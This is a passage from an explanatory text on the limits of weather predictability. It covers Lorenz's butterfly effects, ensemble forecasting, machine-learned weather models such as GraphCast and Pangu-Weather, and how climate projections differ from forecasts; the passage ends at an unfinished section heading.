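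Lorenz also showed why systems that behave this way are unstable. A system whose states stay within bounds must eventually return close to an earlier state. If close states always stayed close, its history would roughly repeat. The weather has daily and yearly cycles but otherwise does not repeat, which Lorenz (1982) took as sufficient evidence that similar states of the atmosphere diverge. This argument needs no computer model, but as Lorenz (1975) pointed out, it does not show how quickly predictability is lost.

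For chaotic systems with one characteristic timescale, such as the three equations, small errors grow on average according to

error(t) = error(0) × e^(λt).

The number λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which very small errors grow, and a positive λ is the usual mark of chaos. If a forecast is useful until its error reaches some tolerance, its range is

T = (1/λ) × ln(tolerance/error(0)).

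If errors double every two days, λ is about 0.35 per day, and observations that are ten times more accurate extend the forecast by ln(10)/λ, or about 6.6 days. Each further tenfold improvement adds another 6.6 days. A 30-day forecast would need a starting error about 33,000 times smaller than the tolerance. That would be very hard to achieve, but this law sets no final limit on how far ahead a forecast can reach.

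The law applies only while errors are small. Growth slows as two forecasts become about as different as two randomly chosen days, because they can hardly differ more. The growth rate also depends on the starting state. Palmer illustrates this with a small ring of nearby starting points in Lorenz's system. A ring that starts in one region moves along without growing, one that starts in another stretches into a banana shape, and one that starts in a third soon spreads over both lobes. Some weather patterns are likewise easier to forecast than others.

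### Why better data may stop helping

The atmosphere contains eddies of many sizes, and larger ones generally last longer. A gust around a building lasts seconds, a cloud perhaps an hour, and a large storm system days. *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (Lorenz, 1969) examines how errors spread between eddies of different sizes. An error in the smallest eddies soon makes them unpredictable. They then disturb eddies about twice their size, which disturb larger ones, until the error reaches the storm systems. Better observations confine the initial error to smaller eddies, but errors spread quickly from small eddies, so each improvement extends the useful forecast by less than the one before.

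The mathematics is a geometric series. In the theory of turbulence that Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1941, the typical speed of an eddy of size ℓ is proportional to ℓ^(1/3). The time it takes to turn over, which is its size divided by its speed, is therefore proportional to ℓ^(2/3). Halving the size multiplies the time by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63. If errors need a time T to spoil the largest eddies from eddies half their size, the total time is

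T × (1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) = T/(1 − 2^(−2/3)) ≈ 2.7T.

The series has infinitely many terms but a finite sum, so the largest eddies become unpredictable after about 2.7T, however small the eddies in which the error starts.

If the largest eddies are 1,000 kilometres across and T is five days, the limit is 13.5 days. If the initial errors affected only eddies of 125 kilometres or less, the forecast would last about ten days, three-quarters of the limit. If they affected only eddies of about 16 kilometres or less, it would last fifteen-sixteenths of the limit, and perfect knowledge of everything smaller would add less than a day. Using the model in his 1969 paper, Lorenz estimated that individual cumulus clouds were predictable for about an hour, storm systems for a few days, and the largest patterns for a few weeks.

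The result depends on how the wind's energy divides among eddies of different sizes, which is called the energy spectrum. Physicists write it as E(k), where k is the wavenumber, which is large for small eddies. Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2019), in *Atmospheric predictability*, give a simple argument that the time for errors to spread at wavenumber k is proportional to (k³E(k))^(−1/2). In Kolmogorov's theory E(k) is proportional to k^(−5/3), which gives the ratio of 0.63. Steeper spectra have less energy in their small eddies, so those eddies turn over more slowly than in Kolmogorov's case:

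| Energy spectrum | Time for errors to spread when eddies are half the size | Sum of all the times |
|---|---|---|
| k^(−5/3) | 0.63 times as long | 2.7T |
| k^(−7/3) | 0.79 times as long | 4.8T |
| k^(−3) | The same | No finite limit |

In the borderline case of a k^(−3) spectrum, the forecast range may not be unlimited, though Lorenz expected it to be. By the simple argument, every halving of the smallest unknown eddies would add another full T, so forecasters could extend their range as far as their instruments allowed. But when Leung and colleagues ran Lorenz's model with this spectrum, the times still shrank slightly with size, and each halving multiplied them by about 0.97. In pairs of fuller simulations, the factor was about 0.85. Both factors give a finite limit, and Leung and colleagues conclude that an unlimited range requires a spectrum steeper than k^(−3).

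According to Durran and Gingrich (2014), in *Atmospheric Predictability*, the real atmosphere's spectrum follows k^(−5/3) at wavelengths below about 400 kilometres and gradually changes to k^(−3) at longer wavelengths. Lorenz's argument therefore works best for the smaller scales. Errors that reach the scale of storm systems grow mainly through the instability that produces the storms.

Critics have also objected that Lorenz's equations describe two-dimensional flow, which tends to produce a k^(−3) spectrum, but he combined them with a k^(−5/3) spectrum. In their 2008 paper *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, Rotunno and Snyder substituted equations that do produce a k^(−5/3) spectrum and found that errors spread in much the same way. The spectrum mattered much more than the choice of equations. This supports the idea that flows with a k^(−5/3) spectrum have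 a finite limit of predictability, but Lorenz's model is still not a good way to calculate that limit in days, because it leaves out the process by which storms draw energy from temperature contrasts.

### The two butterfly effects

People use "butterfly effect" for both of Lorenz's results. If errors grow exponentially, as in his 1963 result, forecasters can predict as far ahead as they like by making the starting error small enough. The multi-scale butterfly effect of 1969 instead sets a finite limit on the forecast range, which they cannot get past by reducing the starting error. Palmer stresses in *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect* that the two kinds of unpredictability are quite different, and in other papers he calls the later one the real butterfly effect.

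Palmer's reason for the name is historical. The butterfly comes from the title of a 1972 talk about whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. The lecture notes *Classical and Quantum Chaos from Foundations to Holography* (2026) credit the title to Philip Merilees, who convened the session. Lorenz's own image had been a sea gull. The talk was an informal account of the 1969 paper. The question cannot be posed with the three equations of 1963, because they contain no small eddies that could disturb large ones.

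Palmer illustrates the limit with a model that forecasts storm systems seven days ahead. If halving the size of its grid boxes adds 3.5 days, halving them again adds 1.75 days, and so on, even infinitely small boxes would extend the range only to 14 days. The Navier–Stokes equations are deterministic, so a perfectly known starting state would allow a perfect forecast, but any error, however small, would make the range finite. *The real butterfly effect* (Palmer, Döring and Seregin, 2014) reviewed whether the three-dimensional equations really have this property, which was then an unsolved mathematical problem. Palmer described it as still unsolved in 2024.

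In real air, however, viscosity smooths out eddies smaller than a millimetre or so. Errors confined to that scale grow exponentially again, so in principle better data could extend the forecast. Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026) show in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* that this doesn't help forecasters, because errors at that scale grow too fast. For a wind of 10 metres a second with eddies a kilometre across, their formula implies that gaining even 100 seconds would require errors about 10^13,700 times smaller. The random motion of the air's molecules would upset the forecast long before anyone reached such precision.

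Whether a real butterfly could cause a tornado is a separate dispute. Pielke, Shen and Zeng (2024), in *Butterfly effects*, replied to Palmer that a butterfly in Brazil cannot cause a tornado in Texas, because friction between molecules absorbs such a small disturbance. Valadão and colleagues tested the idea in a simplified model of turbulence that has one velocity for each range of eddy sizes. A disturbance below the viscous scale shrank at first, sometimes by several orders of magnitude, but then grew. They conclude that the literal effect is possible in theory, although the disturbance may first become too small to distinguish from the motion of molecules. Lorenz noted in the talk that a flap able to cause a tornado could equally prevent one. The effect would change which storms occur on which days, but there is no reason to expect it to cause more storms overall.

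### How much range is left?

Forecasters distinguish practical predictability, the range they reach with present data and models, from intrinsic predictability, the range they could reach with almost perfect ones. The practical range has grown steadily. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) estimated that forecasts for three to ten days ahead had gained about one day per decade, so that a six-day forecast was about as accurate as a five-day forecast ten years earlier. More satellite data, better assimilation, smaller grid boxes and better parameterisations all contributed.

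Forecasters often measure how far ahead forecasts are useful by comparing maps of forecast and actual departures from the seasonal average. They usually consider a forecast useful while the correlation is at least 0.6. For large-scale pressure patterns, good physics-based forecasts now stay above that threshold for about ten days.

Most estimates of the intrinsic limit come from running a model twice from slightly different states and measuring how long the runs take to become unrelated. The two-week figure predates Lorenz's 1969 argument. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) traces it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early global model. Their estimate was based on ordinary exponential growth of errors, and Lorenz later gave a reason to think that better data could not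 extend the limit much.

Vonich and Hakim also list more recent estimates. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues found that reducing the errors in a forecast's starting conditions to a tenth of today's would extend skill in the middle latitudes to about 15 days. Judt used simulations fine enough to represent large thunderstorms and found that errors stopped growing after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics. Buizza and Leutbecher (2015) found some skill up to about 23 days in the averages of many forecasts. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Broad patterns and averages stay predictable longer than the weather at one place and hour. If the limit for individual forecasts is about 15 days, roughly five days of improvement remain, which would take half a century at the past rate.

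These estimates come from models, so faults in the models affect them. Still, an experiment by Selz and Craig (2023), which Palmer describes, supports Lorenz's picture over simple exponential growth. They compared pairs of forecasts whose starting states differed by a thousandth of the typical uncertainty. If errors doubled every two days, such a small error would take about 20 days to grow to the typical size. In the physics-based models it grew far faster at first. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same runs, describes growth by orders of magnitude within a day or two. Machine-learned weather models do not show this rapid growth, and they have reopened the question of how far ahead weather can be predicted.

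Small eddies may set the final limit on forecasts, but Durran and Gingrich argue that errors in them are of no practical importance, because unavoidable errors in the large patterns have the same effect. They ran a version of Lorenz's model with an error only in the smallest eddies, large enough to make those eddies completely unknown. They then ran it with an error of the same absolute size only in the largest eddies, where it was a tiny fraction of the wind speed. After a short time, the errors spread in almost the same way in both runs. Under the k^(−5/3) law, an error that makes 1-kilometre eddies completely unknown is less than 1 per cent of the wind speed in 400-kilometre eddies, and no observing network measures those so precisely.

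Durran and Gingrich also examined 100 forecasts of each of two winter storms on the American east coast. The starting errors were largest at the longest wavelengths, and errors grew at many scales at once rather than first spreading up from the smallest. Palmer describes current forecasts similarly. Observations a few tens of kilometres apart capture the large patterns fairly well but leave eddies of a kilometre or so almost unknown. The errors in these eddies are already about as large as they can be, so the growth forecasters see begins in the large patterns. Better measurements of the large patterns should therefore still improve forecasts, but they would not remove Lorenz's limit, because the small eddies would remain unknown.

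*The real butterfly effect* adds that errors grow rapidly from small scales only intermittently in the atmosphere, so this growth matters much more on some days than on others. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) argues that interactions among many eddies can even make large-scale motion more predictable. But it uses equations for two-dimensional flow without friction, which describe the atmosphere poorly at the small scales where Lorenz's argument is strongest.

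### What a 30 per cent chance of rain means

Forecasters cannot remove errors in the starting state, but they can estimate the effects of those errors. They run an ensemble of typically about 50 forecasts, each from a slightly different starting state that fits the observations. When the forecasts stay close together, the atmosphere is in a predictable state, and forecasters can be more confident than when the forecasts soon spread apart.

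Suppose 15 of the 50 forecasts in an ensemble predict rain in Leeds on Thursday. The simplest estimate of the chance of rain is 30 per cent, though forecasting centres usually adjust this estimate because the forecasts in an ensemble tend to differ too little from one another. A 30 per cent chance means that it will rain on about 30 per cent of the occasions when forecasters give that figure, not that rain will fall for 30 per cent of the day or over 30 per cent of the city.

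One dry Thursday therefore neither confirms nor refutes the forecast. To check forecasts of 30 per cent, we can collect all the days that received one and count how many were wet. If the forecasts are right, 100 independent days could easily include anywhere from 21 to 39 wet ones. For 1,000 days the range is about 271 to 329, which is narrower as a proportion of the total. A centre that issues daily forecasts for 100 towns makes 36,500 of them a year. Neighbouring towns often have similar weather, so these forecasts provide fewer than 36,500 independent tests, but still enough to identify a forecaster who regularly says 30 per cent when the true frequency is 45.

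A forecaster whose percentages match the observed frequencies is well calibrated, but calibration alone is not enough. In a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, someone could say "30 per cent" every day and be perfectly calibrated without looking at a weather map. Meteorologists therefore also use the Brier score,

B = average of (p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The person who always says 30 per cent scores 0.21. A calibrated forecaster who says 10 per cent on half the days and 50 per cent on the other half scores 0.17, because these forecasts separate drier days from wetter ones.

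As an ensemble forecast extends further ahead, its members spread until they differ as much as randomly chosen days from the same season. In the example, the probability of rain then settles at 30 per cent every day, and the score rises to 0.21. The forecast is still calibrated, but it has lost its skill because it gives no more information than a table of past averages.

Before that point, a probability can be more useful than a single prediction. A precaution that costs C and prevents a loss L saves money on average when the probability of the event exceeds C/L. An agency that can prevent a loss of £1 million by spending £200,000 should act when the probability is above 20 per cent, even though most such alarms will be false. Palmer reports that humanitarian agencies now set such thresholds in advance and send food, medicine and shelter before the extreme weather arrives. They used to wait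 until it had struck, because single forecasts were too unreliable.

### El Niño and other slow signals

Some features of the weather are predictable well beyond two weeks because they depend on parts of the Earth that change slowly. The best-known influence of this kind is El Niño, a warming of the surface of the tropical Pacific that occurs every two to seven years and usually lasts for most of a year. The upper ocean stores a lot of heat and moves it slowly, so forecasters can detect a developing El Niño months ahead from measurements below the surface. The warm water shifts the regions of heavy tropical rain, which changes winds far away. Drought becomes more likely in Indonesia and eastern Australia, and heavy rain more likely on the coast of Peru.

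On shorter timescales, forecasters can predict the Madden–Julian oscillation about three or four weeks ahead. This is a region of cloud and rain that travels eastwards around the tropics in 30 to 60 days. Dry soil can also make a heatwave more likely for weeks, because less of the sun's energy goes into evaporating water.

These signals allow forecasters to predict the statistics of the weather, but not its day-to-day sequence. A seasonal forecast might raise the probability of an unusually wet winter from one in three to one in two, but it cannot predict which days will be wet. Leung and colleagues attribute most of the skill beyond two weeks to these slow influences and to averaging over time, which removes the unpredictable details of individual days. Climate projections, which reach decades ahead, depend less on the current state of the ocean and more on changes in the heat the planet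 gains and loses.

Forecasts based on slow signals can also be wrong. In March 2014 the United States weather service announced that conditions favoured an El Niño within six months, and some scientists expected a very strong one. The warming stalled that summer. The service declared a weak El Niño only in March 2015, and the strong one arrived late that year. Forecasts made in the northern spring are the least reliable, because the ocean and the winds are weakly coupled then, and a burst of wind lasting a few days, which nobody can forecast months ahead, can help or hinder the warming.

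## Have AI weather models moved that limit?

Neural networks trained on records of past weather now forecast better than the best physics-based models by most standard measures. Their proven gains are in forecasts up to about two weeks ahead, so they have not passed the limit in practice. But two findings have made researchers question where the limit lies. One group found starting states from which a neural network forecasts real weather for almost a month. Others found that such networks do not reproduce the rapid growth of tiny errors on which Lorenz's argument depends.

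### How a network learns to forecast

The networks learn from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather. Most groups use ERA5, which the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) made by using data assimilation to combine decades of past observations with a single physics-based model. Forty years of ERA5, sampled every six hours, contain about 58,000 states of the atmosphere.

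A neural network takes the place of the rule F:

x(t + Δt) = NN_θ(x(t)).

Training adjusts the settings θ until the network's output is as close as possible to the state that the reanalysis gives for Δt later. Nobody writes the equations of motion into the network. For a longer forecast, the program feeds the output back in as the next input. Three well-known models do this in different ways:

- GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, takes two states six hours apart and produces the state six hours later. Its smaller version describes the air with 83 numbers at each of about 65,000 points, and has 36.7 million settings.
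- Pangu-Weather, from the Chinese company Huawei, consists of four separate networks, which step forward by 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. A seven-day forecast normally uses the 24-hour network seven times, because fewer steps give errors fewer chances to build up.
- GenCast, also from DeepMind, starts from random noise and refines it into a plausible state for 12 hours later, given the two states before. Different noise gives a different forecast, so GenCast can produce an ensemble.

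In 2023 GraphCast's developers reported that it beat ECMWF's best single forecast on 90 per cent of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time, up to ten days ahead. GenCast's developers later reported that it beat ECMWF's ensemble on 97 per cent of 1,320 combinations, up to 15 days ahead. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models, once trained, run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than physics-based ones. ECMWF has run an AI model alongside its physics-based one since February 2025, and *AICON* (2026) describes another global model in operational use.

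Some of the advantage comes from the way people score forecasts. Suppose a storm will lower the pressure by 20 units at either town A or town B, with equal chances. A forecaster who picks one town has a squared error of zero half the time and 20² + 20² = 800 the other half, for an average of 400. A forecaster who predicts a drop of 10 units at both towns always has an error of 10² + 10² = 200, although no such weather can occur. Networks trained to minimise squared error therefore tend to blur their forecasts as uncertainty grows, and they underestimate strong winds and heavy rain. GraphCast blurs less than most, and GenCast largely avoids the problem because each of its forecasts is one possible outcome rather than an average.

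### The estimate of 10³⁰ years

Earlier researchers had good reason to doubt that anyone could forecast the weather from past data alone. The obvious method is to find a past day whose weather map resembles today's and see what followed. Lorenz tried this in 1969 with five years of Northern Hemisphere maps and found no really close matches. In 1994 Huug van den Dool estimated that it would take about 10³⁰ years of records to find two maps of the hemisphere that matched to within observational error.

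A rough calculation shows how such numbers arise. If a map has 33 independent features, and each has a one-in-ten chance of matching today's closely enough, one map in 10³³ will match in all of them. At one map a day, a match would occur about once every 3 × 10³⁰ years.

The estimate is reasonable for matching whole maps, but the networks instead fit a smooth function from one state to the next. This lets them combine what they learned from many days, even though none of those days resembled today as a whole. Hassanzadeh and colleagues give this as one reason the estimate was a poor guide. They add that a network can apply what it learned about a storm in one region to similar storms in another, so it can learn much more from 40 years of data. Their own experiments suggest a third reason, that errors grow more slowly in the networks than in the real atmosphere.

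### Starting states chosen with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim asked how long GraphCast could follow the real weather if it started from the best possible state. They took 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020, and ran a forecast from the ERA5 state at each one. They then compared the forecast with what happened over the following days and changed the starting state to reduce the error:

x_new = x_old − η × ∂L/∂x_old.

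Here L is the error of the whole forecast, the derivative measures how a small change in each starting number affects L, and η sets the size of the correction. They repeated the correction hundreds of times for each starting time, first fitting two days of weather and then extending the period three days at a time, up to 14 days.

The corrections reduced the squared error at ten days by 86 per cent on average, and by at least 77 per cent in every case. Vonich and Hakim fitted 32 days of weather for 61 of the starting times. The correlation for large-scale pressure patterns then stayed above the usual threshold of 0.6 for 27.5 days, and some skill remained at 33 days.

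Finding each starting state required the weather of the following weeks, so these are not forecasts in the ordinary sense. They show that a good starting state exists, but not how to find it in time. Measuring it would be very hard. When Vonich and Hakim made small changes to the starting state, the resulting differences in GraphCast's output doubled about once a day. If errors in real starting states grew at that rate, extending a forecast by 17 days would require starting errors about 130,000 (2¹⁷) times smaller.

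It is also unclear whether the corrections made the starting states more accurate. They may instead have compensated for GraphCast's faults, just as setting a slow watch ahead can make it show the right time tomorrow but would make an accurate watch wrong. Vonich and Hakim therefore gave the corrected states to Pangu-Weather. Its error fell by at most 21 per cent, at four days, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast at the same point, and some of its forecasts became worse.

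Part of this difference arises because Pangu-Weather could use only one of the two corrected states, takes no data on vertical motion, and needed its input converted to a finer grid. The corrections also appear to have been partly real. On average they strengthened the circulation in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, which other evidence suggests is too weak in ERA5.

Vonich and Hakim tested the other explanation in a follow-up dated November 2026, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*. They kept the ERA5 starting state and adjusted GraphCast itself, separately for each of 36 starting dates. Over ten days, this reduced the error by 76 per cent, compared with 79 per cent from changing the starting state and 80 per cent from changing both. So we can't tell from the size of the improvement whether the original error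 was in the starting state or in the model.

They then used Pangu-Weather as a check, accepting a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both models. Without this check, the changed states reduced the error in pressure patterns by 79 per cent in GraphCast and 14 per cent in Pangu-Weather. With it, the reductions were 31 and 21 per cent. Most of the original gain therefore appears to have been specific to GraphCast. Some of the remaining gain may come from faults that the two models share, since both learned from ERA5. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less sure that following the weather for 30 days is evidence of a longer intrinsic limit.

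### The missing growth of tiny errors

In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) ran Pangu-Weather from nearly identical starting states and did not find the initial burst of error growth that occurs in physics-based models. Pangu-Weather's errors still grow exponentially, so it is chaotic, but it lacks the multi-scale butterfly effect.

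Selz and Craig tested more models in *Can AI‐based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?* (2026). None reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. In some, smaller errors did not grow faster, so those models showed no sign of a fundamental limit. In others, errors grew fast at first, but this growth came from numerical noise. Graphics chips round off numbers, and at low precision the rounding keeps adding small differences unrelated to the weather.

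These results weaken any argument that the real limit must be longer because errors grow slowly in AI models. A model without thunderstorms cannot show how quickly thunderstorms disturb the larger flow. Vonich and Hakim reply that GraphCast's forecasts tracked the real atmosphere rather than another GraphCast run, and that small-scale errors may affect large patterns only weakly. Their follow-up makes this reply less persuasive. Forecasts issued in advance would be much better evidence if they could still predict individual weather systems well beyond two weeks.

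Selz and Craig's first test used a model that produces a single forecast. Newer ensemble models might do better, since their training rewards a realistic spread. In September 2026 Chen and colleagues compared four of them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, using 50 forecasts from each model. The four were GenCast, FourCastNet 3, ECMWF's AIFS-ENS and NeuralGCM-ENS, which uses physical equations for the large-scale flow and a neural network for smaller processes. In all four models, wind differences between forecasts grew realistically at scales of 4,000 kilometres and more, and shifted towards larger scales over time.

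At about 400 kilometres, the test provides weaker evidence than its summary suggests. GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and AIFS-ENS began with differences that were already about as large as they could become, so they could not have shown rapid growth. Only NeuralGCM-ENS began with much smaller differences, which shrank for a few hours and then levelled off. The evidence that growth is missing at this scale therefore comes from one model and from forecasts from one date, 26 June 2021. In a separate result, the three models without physical equations contained realistic amounts of energy at small scales but did not transfer it to larger scales as the physics-based model did.

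### Forecasting the past

Hassanzadeh and colleagues proposed an explanation for both the networks' accuracy and the missing growth. They first trained a network to run backwards, producing yesterday's state from today's. It had the same design as their forecasting network and used the same ERA5 data. The forecasts were skilful for 9.1 days and these "backcasts" for 6.5.

For a physics-based model, this should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing destroy information about the past. Heat spreading along a metal bar shows why. A ripple in the bar's temperature fades as e^(−κk²t), where t is time, κ measures how quickly heat spreads through the bar, and k is inversely proportional to the ripple's width. If a broad ripple fades to 37 per cent of its size, or e^(−1), in an hour, a ripple a quarter as wide fades to e^(−16) in the same time. Running the calculation backwards therefore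 multiplies any error in the narrow ripple by e^16, or almost nine million, every hour. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran physical equations backwards, the results soon became absurdly large.

Their explanation is coarse-graining, the removal of small scales, fast changes or some variables from the description of a system. ERA5 comes from a model with a grid of about 31 kilometres, so it contains no individual thunderstorms, and a network with a 24-hour step skips everything that happens within the day. The resulting description is smoother than the real atmosphere. Large weather systems usually move steadily enough that today's map contains much information about yesterday's.

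To test this, they needed a system whose small scales they could include or leave out. They used the Lorenz 96 system, which Lorenz designed as a simple model of interacting scales. It has eight slow variables, X₁ to X₈, arranged in a ring like places around a circle of latitude. Each slow variable is linked to 32 small, fast ones, written Y. With the constants they used, the slow variables follow

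dX_i/dt = X_(i−1)(X_(i+1) − X_(i−2)) − X_i + 20 − (sum of the 32 Ys linked to X_i).

The product carries disturbances around the ring, −X_i acts like friction, and the 20 supplies energy at a constant rate. The Ys follow a similar equation but change about ten times as fast.

They trained 12 networks of the same design, half to forecast and half to backcast. Some received only the slow variables and others all 264. The time step was one, five or ten times that of the program that solved the equations. The networks with only the slow variables and the longest step behaved like the AI weather models. They forecast well and backcast with some skill, and their smaller errors grew no faster than larger ones. The networks with all the variables and the shortest step behaved much more like the equations. Their backcasts blew up and tiny errors grew rapidly, but their forecasts of the slow variables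 were about seven times worse.

More complete data can make forecasts worse because a network never learns the equations perfectly, and the fast variables, when included, amplify its small mistakes. The coarse-grained network learns only the fast variables' average effect on the slow ones. Its Lyapunov exponent for the slow variables was about eight times smaller than the true one, so errors of a given size would take about eight times as long to spoil a forecast.

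This also explains why a finer grid usually helps a physics-based model but may not help a network. A finer grid makes the physics-based model less dependent on hand-made parameterisations. A network learns a substitute for these from data, so it can include the average effect of clouds without the rapid errors that come from simulating them. Networks may therefore outperform physics-based models partly because they have less of this kind of structural model error.

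Hassanzadeh and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in Pangu-Weather, which has four published networks with different time steps. Forecasts were skilful for 9.3 days with the 24-hour network, but for only 2.0 days with the one-hour network run continuously. Tiny errors also grew much faster in the one-hour network, beginning at small scales and spreading to larger ones.

However, the one-hour network has to run 240 times for a ten-day forecast, while the 24-hour network runs only ten times. In *Nipping the Butterfly Effect in the Bud*, Cai and Lin (2026) studied a weather model that repeatedly takes its own output as input. Its one-hour forecasts looked just like real weather to the eye, but a simple classifier could tell the two apart almost every time. Each forecast was therefore slightly unlike the training data, which made the next one less accurate. The fall to 2.0 days could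 come largely from this accumulation of errors, even if the one-hour network recovered no physics.

The Lorenz 96 experiments provide some evidence against that alternative. Networks that received only the slow variables mostly kept their coarse-grained behaviour even at the shortest step, so taking more steps was not enough to produce rapid error growth. But ERA5 has too little small-scale detail for the same test on real weather. Hassanzadeh and colleagues report that the one-hour network produces too much variation at the smallest scales and can become unstable near the poles. In physics-based models, errors grow fastest where rain is falling, but the network's errors do not necessarily do so. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that the network has the real butterfly effect. Coarse-graining is a well-supported explanation for Lorenz 96 and a plausible one for the atmosphere.

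If it is right, the slow growth of errors is useful for a single forecast but misleading for an ensemble. Thunderstorms disturb the real atmosphere whether or not the network includes them, so an ensemble made by slightly changing the network's starting state may spread too little and give overconfident probabilities. Chen and colleagues cite a study that tried three ways of making such an ensemble with Pangu-Weather, and all three underestimated the uncertainty.

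### Weather outside the record

Average scores mostly reflect ordinary days, so they can hide failures on rare ones. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that ECMWF's physics-based model forecast record-breaking heat, cold and wind better than the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi at almost every lead time. The AI models predicted too few records and made the extremes too mild, and their errors were larger when the weather broke the old record by more.

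Qiang Sun and colleagues (2025) deliberately created such a gap by removing every tropical cyclone of categories 3 to 5 from the training data of an AI model, FourCastNet. The model's forecasts of category 5 storms were much too weak, so it had not learned from weaker storms how strong ones develop. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model could forecast strong storms there with some skill, because its training data still included strong storms from other basins.

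In April 2024 Dubai had about twice as much rain as the heaviest fall for that region in GraphCast's training data, and GraphCast predicted the storm eight days ahead. Sun and colleagues later found evidence that it had learned from similar storms elsewhere, but none that it had extrapolated from weaker storms near Dubai. An event can therefore be unprecedented in one place and still resemble events elsewhere in the training data. Learning from other regions doesn't help with weather more extreme than anything in the global record, which is a case of distribution shift. Physics-based models have an advantage in such cases because the laws of motion still hold in a record storm, although engineers tuned some of their parameterisations on ordinary weather.

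### Prediction without a complete model

Landgrebe and Smith deny that anyone can obtain the equations and starting data of a complex system. GraphCast has no explicit equations and only an approximate starting state, yet it forecasts large weather patterns better than models built on the known physics. Useful prediction therefore doesn't require a complete model, at least for selected quantities over a limited time. Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion, however, concerns emulation, which requires much more. A network that emulated the atmosphere would reproduce the rapid growth of tiny errors and would fail when run backwards. In the Lorenz 96 experiments, the networks that came closest to behaving this way were the worst forecasters.

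Good forecasts are thus weak evidence that a model works the way the atmosphere does. The steps inside a network may also not follow the order of events in the weather. Craig (2026), in *The physics of AI weather models*, found that the early layers of GraphCast and another model, Aurora, make large-scale changes and the later layers make smaller-scale ones. This suggests that the models start with a broad pattern and add detail, rather than working through the six hours in order.

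The success also depends on physics-based models outside the networks. Forecasters used one to turn scattered observations into the 40 years of complete maps in ERA5, and they generally use another to prepare the starting state for each day's AI forecast. For most complex systems, such as an economy or a living cell, nobody has a comparable record of the whole state at regular intervals, or known laws with which to reconstruct one.

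## How can climate be projected for decades when weather cannot be forecast for a month?

We can safely predict that July will be warmer than January in Leeds in 2050, even though we can't predict whether it will rain there on 15 July that year. Rain on a given day depends on the exact state of the atmosphere, which forecasters can't predict more than about two weeks ahead. July is warmer because the tilt of the Earth's axis gives Leeds more sunlight then.

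In 1975 Lorenz distinguished two kinds of predictability. The first is how well we can predict a system's development from a known starting state, which weather forecasts rely on. The second is how well we can predict changes in its statistics when outside conditions change, which projections for the end of the century rely on almost entirely. Climate is the statistics of weather over a long period, usually 30 years, and the outside conditions include the sun's output, volcanic dust and greenhouse gases. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, therefore warn against treating a climate projection as a very long weather forecast.

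### What doubling carbon dioxide does

The Earth absorbs sunlight and returns energy to space as infrared radiation. Carbon dioxide (CO₂) absorbs some of this radiation on its way out, so adding more reduces the outflow, and the planet warms until the outflow matches the absorbed sunlight again. Climate scientists call the initial imbalance the forcing, F. In watts per square metre, it is approximately

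F = 5.35 × ln(C/C₀),

where C₀ is the old concentration and C the new one. Doubling the concentration gives 5.35 × ln 2 = 3.7. Today's concentration is about one and a half times the pre-industrial one, which gives 2.2.

A warmer planet radiates more. The feedback parameter λ is the extra energy that leaves, in watts per square metre, for each degree of warming. After a warming of T degrees, the remaining imbalance is

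N = F − λT.

Warming stops when N reaches zero, which happens at T = F/λ. If λ is 1.2, doubling CO₂ eventually warms the planet by 3.7/1.2, or about 3.1 °C, which is called the equilibrium climate sensitivity. If λ is 0.8 the warming is 4.6 °C, and if λ is 1.8 it is 2.1 °C. Because λ is in the denominator, lowering it changes the warming more than raising it by the same amount. Lowering λ from 1.2 to 0.8 adds 1.5 °C, while the larger change from 1.2 to 1.8 removes only 1.0 °C. This is one reason scientists have found it harder to rule out high sensitivities than low ones.

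Several processes determine the value of λ. In its 2021 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, estimated the basic increase in radiation from a warmer planet at about 3.2. Warmer air holds more water vapour, a greenhouse gas, and this effect, combined with changes in how temperature varies with height, subtracts about 1.3. Melting snow and ice expose darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight, which subtracts about 0.35, and changes in clouds subtract about 0.4. The result is a little under 1.2, and clouds contribute most of the uncertainty.

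The oceans delay the warming. If CO₂ has doubled and the planet has warmed by 1.8 °C so far, N is 3.7 − 1.2 × 1.8, or about 1.5 watts per square metre, and most of that energy is heating the sea. Full climate models calculate these processes place by place instead of assuming a single λ, but the same energy budget applies to them.

### Projections depend on emissions

Unlike a forecast, a climate projection is conditional on emissions following a given path. The IPCC projected that temperatures in 2081–2100 would be above those of the late nineteenth century by 1.8 °C if emissions fall quickly, 2.7 °C on a middle path, and 4.4 °C if they are very high. The likely range on the middle path was 2.1 to 3.5 °C.

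Climate models do not predict which emissions path the world will take. That depends on politics, prices and technology, and partly on how people respond to the projections. Checking a projection therefore requires comparing actual emissions with those the modeller assumed. If emissions were lower than assumed and the planet warmed less than projected, the climate model may still be right.

### Does chaotic weather make climate unpredictable?

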